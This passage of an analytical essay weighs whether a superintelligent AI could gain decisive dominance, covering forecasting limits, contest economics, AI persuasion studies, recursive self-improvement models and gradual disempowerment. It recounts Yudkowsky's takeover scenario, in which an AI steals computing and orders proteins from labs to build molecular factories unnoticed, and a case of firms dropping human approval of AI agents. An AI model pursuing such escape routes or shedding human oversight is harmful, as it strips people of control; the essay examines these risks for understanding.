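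AI weather models have reopened the question of how far ahead weather can be predicted. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions of Google DeepMind's GraphCast until its forecasts matched what later happened. The forecasts then stayed useful for 27.5 days, but nobody could have made these adjustments without knowing the outcome. When they put the same starting conditions into another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the average improvement peaked at 21% on day four, compared with 86% at day ten in GraphCast. Many of the adjustments were therefore probably compensating for GraphCast's own faults. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) got similar improvements by adjusting GraphCast itself instead of the starting conditions.

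Another reason to doubt that these forecasts have broken the two-week limit comes from *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026), which found that AI weather models lack the very rapid growth of tiny errors that limits physics-based forecasts. The paper traces this to training data that leave out small, fast changes. The omission also seems to improve the models' forecasts. The version of Pangu-Weather that forecasts in one-day steps is useful for 9.3 days, while the version that uses one-hour steps is useful for only 2.0. Extra detail can therefore make a forecast worse, much as irrelevant information misled some reasoning models.

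Planners need less foresight when they can change course often. A ship's captain who gets a new five-day forecast every morning can cross an ocean without a 15-day forecast, because new measurements replace the errors that built up in the old forecast with smaller ones. Foresight matters more for decisions that can't be changed later.

### Contests between unequal players

Suppose one player in the $100 contest can produce effort at half the rival's cost, perhaps because its AI model needs half as much computing for the same work. Each player's chance of winning is still its share of the total effort.

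The two players end up spending the same amount of money. A 1% increase in effort raises either player's chance of winning by the same amount, so both stop at the same spending, which is $22.22 here. The stronger player gets twice as much effort for it and wins two thirds of the time. In general, as Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026) show in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, its chance of winning such a contest is:

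rival's cost of effort / (own cost of effort + rival's cost of effort)

The advantage is larger when the highest effort wins outright and both players still pay for theirs, as in a race between trading firms to act on the same news. Both players need to be unpredictable, because a rival who knew the other's effort would either slightly exceed it or make no effort and save the money. Suppose a unit of effort costs the weaker player $1 and the stronger one 50 cents. The weaker player never makes more than 100 units of effort, since that would cost more than the $100 prize. The stronger player picks any amount up to 100 with equal likelihood. The weaker player makes no effort half the time and otherwise picks an amount in the same way.

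The stronger player wins every contest in which the weaker one does nothing and half of the rest, or three quarters overall. On average, each spends $25, and the stronger player nets $50 while the weaker one nets nothing, in line with the formulas in Mealem and Nitzan's *Contest effort*.

| Stronger player's cost of effort | Wins if effort buys lottery tickets | Wins if the highest effort wins | Weaker player's profit with lottery tickets | Weaker player's profit if the highest effort wins |
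|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as rival's | 50% | 50% | $25.00 | $0 |
| Half | 67% | 75% | $11.11 | $0 |
| One tenth | 91% | 95% | $0.83 | $0 |

Even a tenfold advantage leaves the weaker player some chance of winning a single contest, but it also makes that player try less. Mealem and Nitzan report that awarding the win to whoever makes the most effort produces more total effort than the lottery only if the stronger player's advantage is less than about 2.4 to 1. Above that ratio, the weaker player makes no effort too often.

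### How small advantages add up

A player who has a two-thirds chance of winning each round will often lose a single round. But if there are 101 independent rounds and whoever wins the most takes the whole prize, that player gets it 99.97% of the time. If each round has its own prize, the same player wins only about 67 of the 101 prizes on average.

| Chance of winning each round | Chance of winning most of 101 rounds | Expected share of 101 separate prizes |
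|---|---|---|
| 51% | 58% | 51% |
| 55% | 84% | 55% |
| 67% | 99.97% | 67% |

A chess game is more like the single large prize, since small advantages from many moves can add up to one win. Trading is more like the separate prizes, because a firm that wins one speed race still gets nothing from the next if it loses.

A player with a very small advantage needs many rounds to be almost sure of finishing ahead. A player with a 51% chance of winning each round needs about 24,000 rounds to have a 99.9% chance of winning most of them, while a player with a 55% chance needs about 950. Halving the advantage over an even chance roughly quadruples the number of rounds needed.

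Extra rounds help only if their outcomes are independent. Suppose a trading strategy works in two of three kinds of market, and the market stays the same for all 101 rounds. The strategy then wins either every round or none, so its chance of winning most of them is still two thirds.

The calculation also assumes that the weaker player keeps trying. Suppose effort again costs the stronger player half as much, and whoever wins the most rounds takes $100. For the stronger player to keep winning two thirds of the rounds, each player would have to spend about 49 cents in total. But the weaker player's chance of the prize would be worth less than 3 cents, so that player would do better to give up. If the $100 were instead split into 101 equal prizes, one per round, each player would spend about $22 in total, and the weaker one would expect to win $33. An organiser who wants both players to keep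 trying can therefore do better by splitting the prize after a close result. Fan and colleagues prove that when luck matters enough in each round, total effort is highest if the prize is split equally unless one player wins by a large enough margin.

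## Does the smartest AI system come to dominate?

Some writers on AI think that the first system to become much more intelligent than people could win a contest that never has to be fought again. It would become dominant, meaning that it would get its way against everyone else combined, and go on doing so. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this case in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, worked on the part about growth. The argument has four premises:

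1. AI can become far more intelligent than any human.
2. Greater intelligence brings greater power.
3. A lead compounds, because a smarter system is better at making itself smarter still.
4. Rivals can't catch up or join forces in time.

Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky treated it as certain that the smartest AI system would come to dominate. Bostrom thought a single winner was likely if AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it within days or weeks, and much less likely if that took decades. Yudkowsky treated how much an AI gains by using its intelligence to become more intelligent as an open problem.

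### How much room there is above human intelligence

In March 2026 the AI researcher François Chollet suggested that there may not be much room for AI to surpass smart humans in intelligence. In posts quoted by Noahpinion, an economics blog, he describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with a best possible value. He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because at some point the ball is nearly perfect. He thinks smart humans are some way short of the limit, but close enough that talk of an AI with an IQ of 10,000 makes no sense.

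The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many tasks have a high "irreducible error". For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, nobody can call more than 60% of the tosses correctly on average, however clever they are. Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people are already near the limit in many fields, and predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than them at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events. They accept that chess is an exception.

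One reason to doubt that humans are near a general ceiling on intelligence is that our brains were limited by things that don't limit a data centre. An ape has only so many hours a day to eat, and in González-Forero's model brains stopped growing because further growth no longer increased the number of offspring. Yudkowsky adds that evolution doesn't seem to have needed ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from earlier apes to *Homo erectus*, which is the opposite of what we would expect if each gain were much harder than the last. He admits this is a great simplification.

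Chollet's limit also applies to how well one mind uses its information, and Bostrom counted speed and numbers as forms of superintelligence. An AI system that thinks no better than a good engineer, but runs a thousand copies at ten times the speed, is a formidable rival. Chollet accepts that machines have these advantages but thinks people can get most of them from notebooks, computers and other tools. Noahpinion replies that people who work together have to pass everything they know through speech and writing, which is slow and loses a lot of information. AI models learned to communicate from patterns too complicated for anyone to write down, after linguists had spent decades looking for simple rules that would explain how people do it.

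Mathematics had a good deal of room for extra intelligence to help. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems and people relying heavily on them solved dozens of open problems within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. In October OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model, and 63% of those results were complete solutions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, including them raises the cost to about $1,100 to $11,000 per result, which is still very little for a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve.

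This makes it hard to believe that people were close to the best possible at reasoning in general. It doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, though, since a proof doesn't involve chance.

### Whether the cleverest people have the most power

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman challenged the second premise in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022). They argue that if processing information better brought power, the most powerful people would be the cleverest. But chief executives score only about one standard deviation above average on tests of cognitive ability, which puts them around the top sixth of the population, well below what one would expect of leading mathematicians. Barak and Edelman think extra ability stops helping over long periods because so much is unpredictable.

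Swedish earnings data fit this. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the incomes of about 59,000 men with their scores on military service tests. Average scores rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them.

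The level of those scores is weaker evidence than it looks. If ability and income had a correlation of 0.4, and each extra bit of ability helped as much as the last, the top 1% of earners would still average only about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in ability, because luck and other qualities also affect income. The flattening is harder to explain away, but the Swedish test sorts men into only nine grades, so it can't be used to distinguish very able men from exceptional ones.

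A bigger problem is that all these people are human. The difference in intelligence between a chief executive and a mathematician is small compared with the differences the first premise is about. A study of human chess players could have found that the best ones win through stamina and preparation as much as talent, but we would have learned nothing from it about engines that can beat a grandmaster despite starting without a knight.

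Many routes to power depend more on persuasion than on test scores, and researchers have measured AI's persuasiveness directly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human for about 15 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. These debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

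Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Eight hours of this didn't significantly improve their results. The AI normally replied almost at once with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. But when it had to write at human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

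Chollet could be right that the best humans are nearly as persuasive as possible in a single short message, but the AI still wins because it can deliver far more information in the same time. Its advantage also extended beyond changing opinions, as AI raised more than three times as much real money for charity as professional canvassers did. But each person in these experiments talked to only one persuader. In an election, both sides can use the same AI, which would remove much of the advantage for either.

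Mathematical ability leads to power less directly. In October, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's 372 results, though he expected some once people understood the ideas. Other mathematics has more immediate uses. For example, a fast way to solve certain problems would break much of the encryption now in use.

### Forecasting against the best humans

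Forecasting is the ability a would-be ruler needs most, and the one about which Narayanan and Kapoor made a definite prediction. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots with a team of ten professional human forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they trailed by 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer, and that the summer gap was far too small to distinguish from chance. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

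Other comparisons point the same way. In July 2026 Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced a tie with people who have exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the humans made their forecasts in 2024 and haven't competed since, which is a fair complaint, though Good Judgment sells forecasts by such people. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. By August AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament, and he had changed his mind. (He also works with an AI forecasting company.)

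Betting markets are harder to beat than individual people. In a pseudonymous analysis by Dominus (2026), 527 AI and human forecasters on ForecastBench could see the market price before they answered. None reliably improved on that price, and 442 did worse. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four leading models forecast all 104 matches of the tournament, and none was more accurate overall than the bookmaker's odds. The four models picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches, so none would have had much foresight that the others lacked.

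We would expect roughly this pattern, with everyone close to the market price, if irreducible error were high. But we would also expect it if AI were passing through the human level and still improving. Bots closed a 20-point gap in about a year and have only just caught up with the professionals. If the two are still level after another two years of better models, the case for a ceiling will be much stronger.

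Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, such as who will win an election, but that nobody knows how well this skill carries over to conditional questions, such as how the election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Someone who wants power needs to answer conditional questions, because choosing between plans means forecasting what each would lead to.

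### When AI does the AI research

The third premise turns a lead into a bigger lead. In Jones's research equation, new knowledge per year is δ × H^λ × A^φ. Let A, the stock of knowledge, stand for the efficiency of AI algorithms, and let AI systems do all the research, so that H is the number of AI researchers. Suppose also that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. H then rises in proportion to A, and dividing new knowledge by A gives:

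growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ + φ − 1)

If the exponent is positive, progress speeds up as A rises, with no extra computers and no extra people. That happens when:

λ > 1 − φ

Extra researchers have to add new ideas faster than ideas get harder to find. The table assumes that the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes a year and that φ is 0.5.

| λ | First doubling | Second doubling | Fifth doubling |
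|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 12 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| 0.50 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.25 | 12 months | 14 months | 24 months |

In the first row, the doublings come so quickly that efficiency becomes infinite after a little over six years. In practice some limit would intervene, but a lot could happen first. In the last row, progress still slows down even though AI does all the research.

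Yudkowsky compares the threshold for self-sustaining AI improvement to the one crossed by the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. If the average had been just below 1, the reaction would have died away. The doubling was this slow only because a few of the neutrons were released late. If all of them had been released immediately, it would have taken a tenth of a second. For AI, the comparable delay is the time needed to build chip factories and data centres. Yudkowsky's fast scenario needs a system that can improve a long way through better software before it has to wait for new hardware.

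The answer then depends on whether λ / (1 − φ) is above 1. During steady growth, this ratio equals the growth rate of knowledge divided by the growth rate of research effort, so past data give an estimate. The earlier figures for computer chips, a three-million-fold improvement with 18 times as many researchers, imply a ratio of about 5. Those for crops imply a third at most. The ratio for AI could be above 1, as for chips, or below 1, as for crops.

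Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the ratio for AI at about 1, which is the threshold. Algorithms became roughly three times as efficient each year, while research staff and computing for experiments also roughly tripled. But estimates of the algorithmic gains vary a lot. The paper cites one of tenfold a year, which would make the ratio 2.1, and another of 2.5-fold, which would make it 0.8.

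People still do some of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues also ask how much a better model helps them. They measure models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which making training about 15% more efficient raises a model's score by one point. With a ratio of 1, the loop sustains itself if a one-point gain makes research at least 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate is that AI's effect on productivity falls short of the threshold. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. From February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers was unclear, to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded, and reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is too high. Thomas Kwa of METR estimated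 from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce that AI made individual researchers more than twice as productive. A twofold gain would be only about 4% a point.

The average could hide a recent change, though. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight of the 16 points, each of those eight brought a 19% gain, and we have already passed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the return per point has been rising. In one set of AI research decisions, Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025.

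### What experiments do to the feedback

Research on AI also takes experiments, and experiments take computing. In 2024, by one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development went on final training runs, with the rest going mostly on experiments. Suppose research effort depends partly on AI researchers, with weight s, and partly on experimental computing, which stays fixed. The condition for acceleration becomes:

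s × λ > 1 − φ

With λ at 0.75 and φ at 0.5, AI researchers need a weight of more than two thirds for progress to speed up. If λ / (1 − φ) is exactly 1, no weight is enough, and any shortage of experimental computing slows progress down. The formula leaves out a smarter researcher's ability to get more from each experiment, which may be the most important benefit of having such a researcher.

The formula also assumes that researchers can partly replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, the two replace each other easily, which makes a fast software-only takeoff plausible. In the other, which accounts for experiments having to grow along with the largest models, they hardly replace each other at all, which makes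 such a takeoff close to impossible. The data aren't enough to tell which version is right.

An acceleration could start and then stall. Software that uses 50% of the hardware's capacity can become at most twice as fast. AI could also become superb at work that a computer can check, including much of AI research, without improving nearly as much at anything else. But two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), say the evidence for these limits isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI does a growing share of the company's AI development, but that a system able to build its successor alone hasn't arrived and is "not inevitable".

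People who follow AI closely still disagree by a decade or more about how fast it will advance. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade. AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his forecast. Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for the automation of all work was 2040.

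Evidence from mathematics supports Patel only up to a point. Proofs need no laboratory and computers can check them, so mathematics shows what AI can do when the work is almost entirely thinking. Most AI development isn't like that, as the spending on computing for experiments suggests, though it is still closer to mathematics than most work is.

### How long a lead lasts

So far, leads in AI have been short. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about three months behind the best closed ones on average, and the gap was still a matter of months in late 2026. Alexander puts general models like ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. Ideas spread as employees change jobs and researchers publish, and a company can train a model on the answers of a rival's model. These figures compare models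 that people can use, so they leave out any lead a company gains by keeping its best model to itself.

The advantage of a three-month lead depends on how fast AI is improving. Each year, algorithms become about three times as efficient, and the computing used to train the largest models has been growing four- to fivefold. A rival three months behind therefore has about half as much effective computing and scores roughly four points lower on Epoch's index. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the gap would be about 20 points, more than separates Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Opus 4.8. The fourth premise therefore depends heavily on the third, because without an acceleration, a lead of a few months gives only a modest and short-lived advantage.

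To dominate, a leader must also be stronger than all its rivals combined. As a crude measure, suppose each side's strength is its computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. A leader with a share s of the world's computing power then needs algorithms (1 − s) / s times as efficient as its rivals' to match their combined strength.

| Leader's share of computing | Advantage needed | Lead needed at threefold progress a year | Lead needed if progress is ten times as fast |
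|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 times | 15 months | 6 to 7 weeks |
| 5% | 19 times | 32 months | 3 months |
| 1% | 99 times | 50 months | 5 months |

At today's pace of progress, these leads are far longer than any AI company has held. If progress were ten times as fast, the leads some companies hold now would be about long enough.

The table overstates the rivals' strength in one respect, because it assumes they pool everything they have. Real coalitions form slowly, and each member would like the others to carry the burden. Rivals may see no reason to form one if the leader's advantage isn't yet obvious. The table also overstates the leader's strength, because it counts only computing. The United States was the only country with atomic weapons between 1945 and 1949, yet it did not come to rule the world.

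The smartest AI system still needs chips, electricity and permission to use them. Noahpinion's example is Zeiss, the German company that makes mirrors for the machines that produce advanced chips. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a millimetre high. Nobody can steal the method, because it consists of many small tricks spread among employees who couldn't list them all. AI might learn these tricks from cameras and sensors in the factory, but only if the factory's owner installed them. Governments and neighbours can also be obstacles. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

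Yudkowsky answers that an intelligent system looks for a way around each obstacle. In his scenario, an AI steals or buys computing, works out how proteins fold, and emails designs to laboratories that make proteins to order, some of which deliver within three days. It uses the proteins to build molecular factories and no longer needs chips made by other people. The plan is clever because it relies on services almost anyone can buy, but it assumes that the designs work after very few trials. AI largely solved the protein-folding step in 2020, and no molecular factories have followed. Building them may only require a much smarter designer. But if it also requires years of experiments, the AI would have to get through those years without anyone noticing or stopping it.

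### Displacement without a winner

People could lose control to AI even if no single system got ahead of the rest. Dan Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), argues that competition between companies and between armies will favour whichever AI systems gain the most influence, much as natural selection favours the organisms that leave the most descendants. This could happen without anyone wanting it and without the AI systems cooperating.

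Suppose ten companies each pay people to approve what their AI agents decide. One of them drops the approvals, cuts its costs by 10% and takes customers from the rest. The others follow within a year, and market shares go back to where they were. As in the contest for a $100 prize, none of the ten has gained on its rivals, but people no longer make the decisions at any of them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this to governments and culture. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If most tax revenue came from companies run by AI, a government would lose much less by neglecting its citizens. Voters could object, but by then the companies might have far more influence over policy and over what voters read, and each loss of people's influence makes the next one harder to prevent.

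Under present laws, people can own AI systems and live on the profits, and they don't need a job to vote. Kulveit and colleagues worry that those laws might not last once the people they protect had little left to bargain with. There are few historical examples to go by, since every state and economy until now has needed a great many people.

There is little sign so far that AI is displacing workers. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, which implies slightly fewer workers. They could be wrong, and they were describing AI weaker than today's.

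Collective displacement requires the first two premises in some form, but not the third or the fourth. AI doesn't have to be much more intelligent than people to displace them, as long as it is good enough and cheaper. The spread of methods that keeps any one system from pulling ahead also gives capable AI to every company that might replace its staff. If a government made the leading companies share their best models, it would reduce the risk of a single winner, but companies would probably replace their staff sooner.
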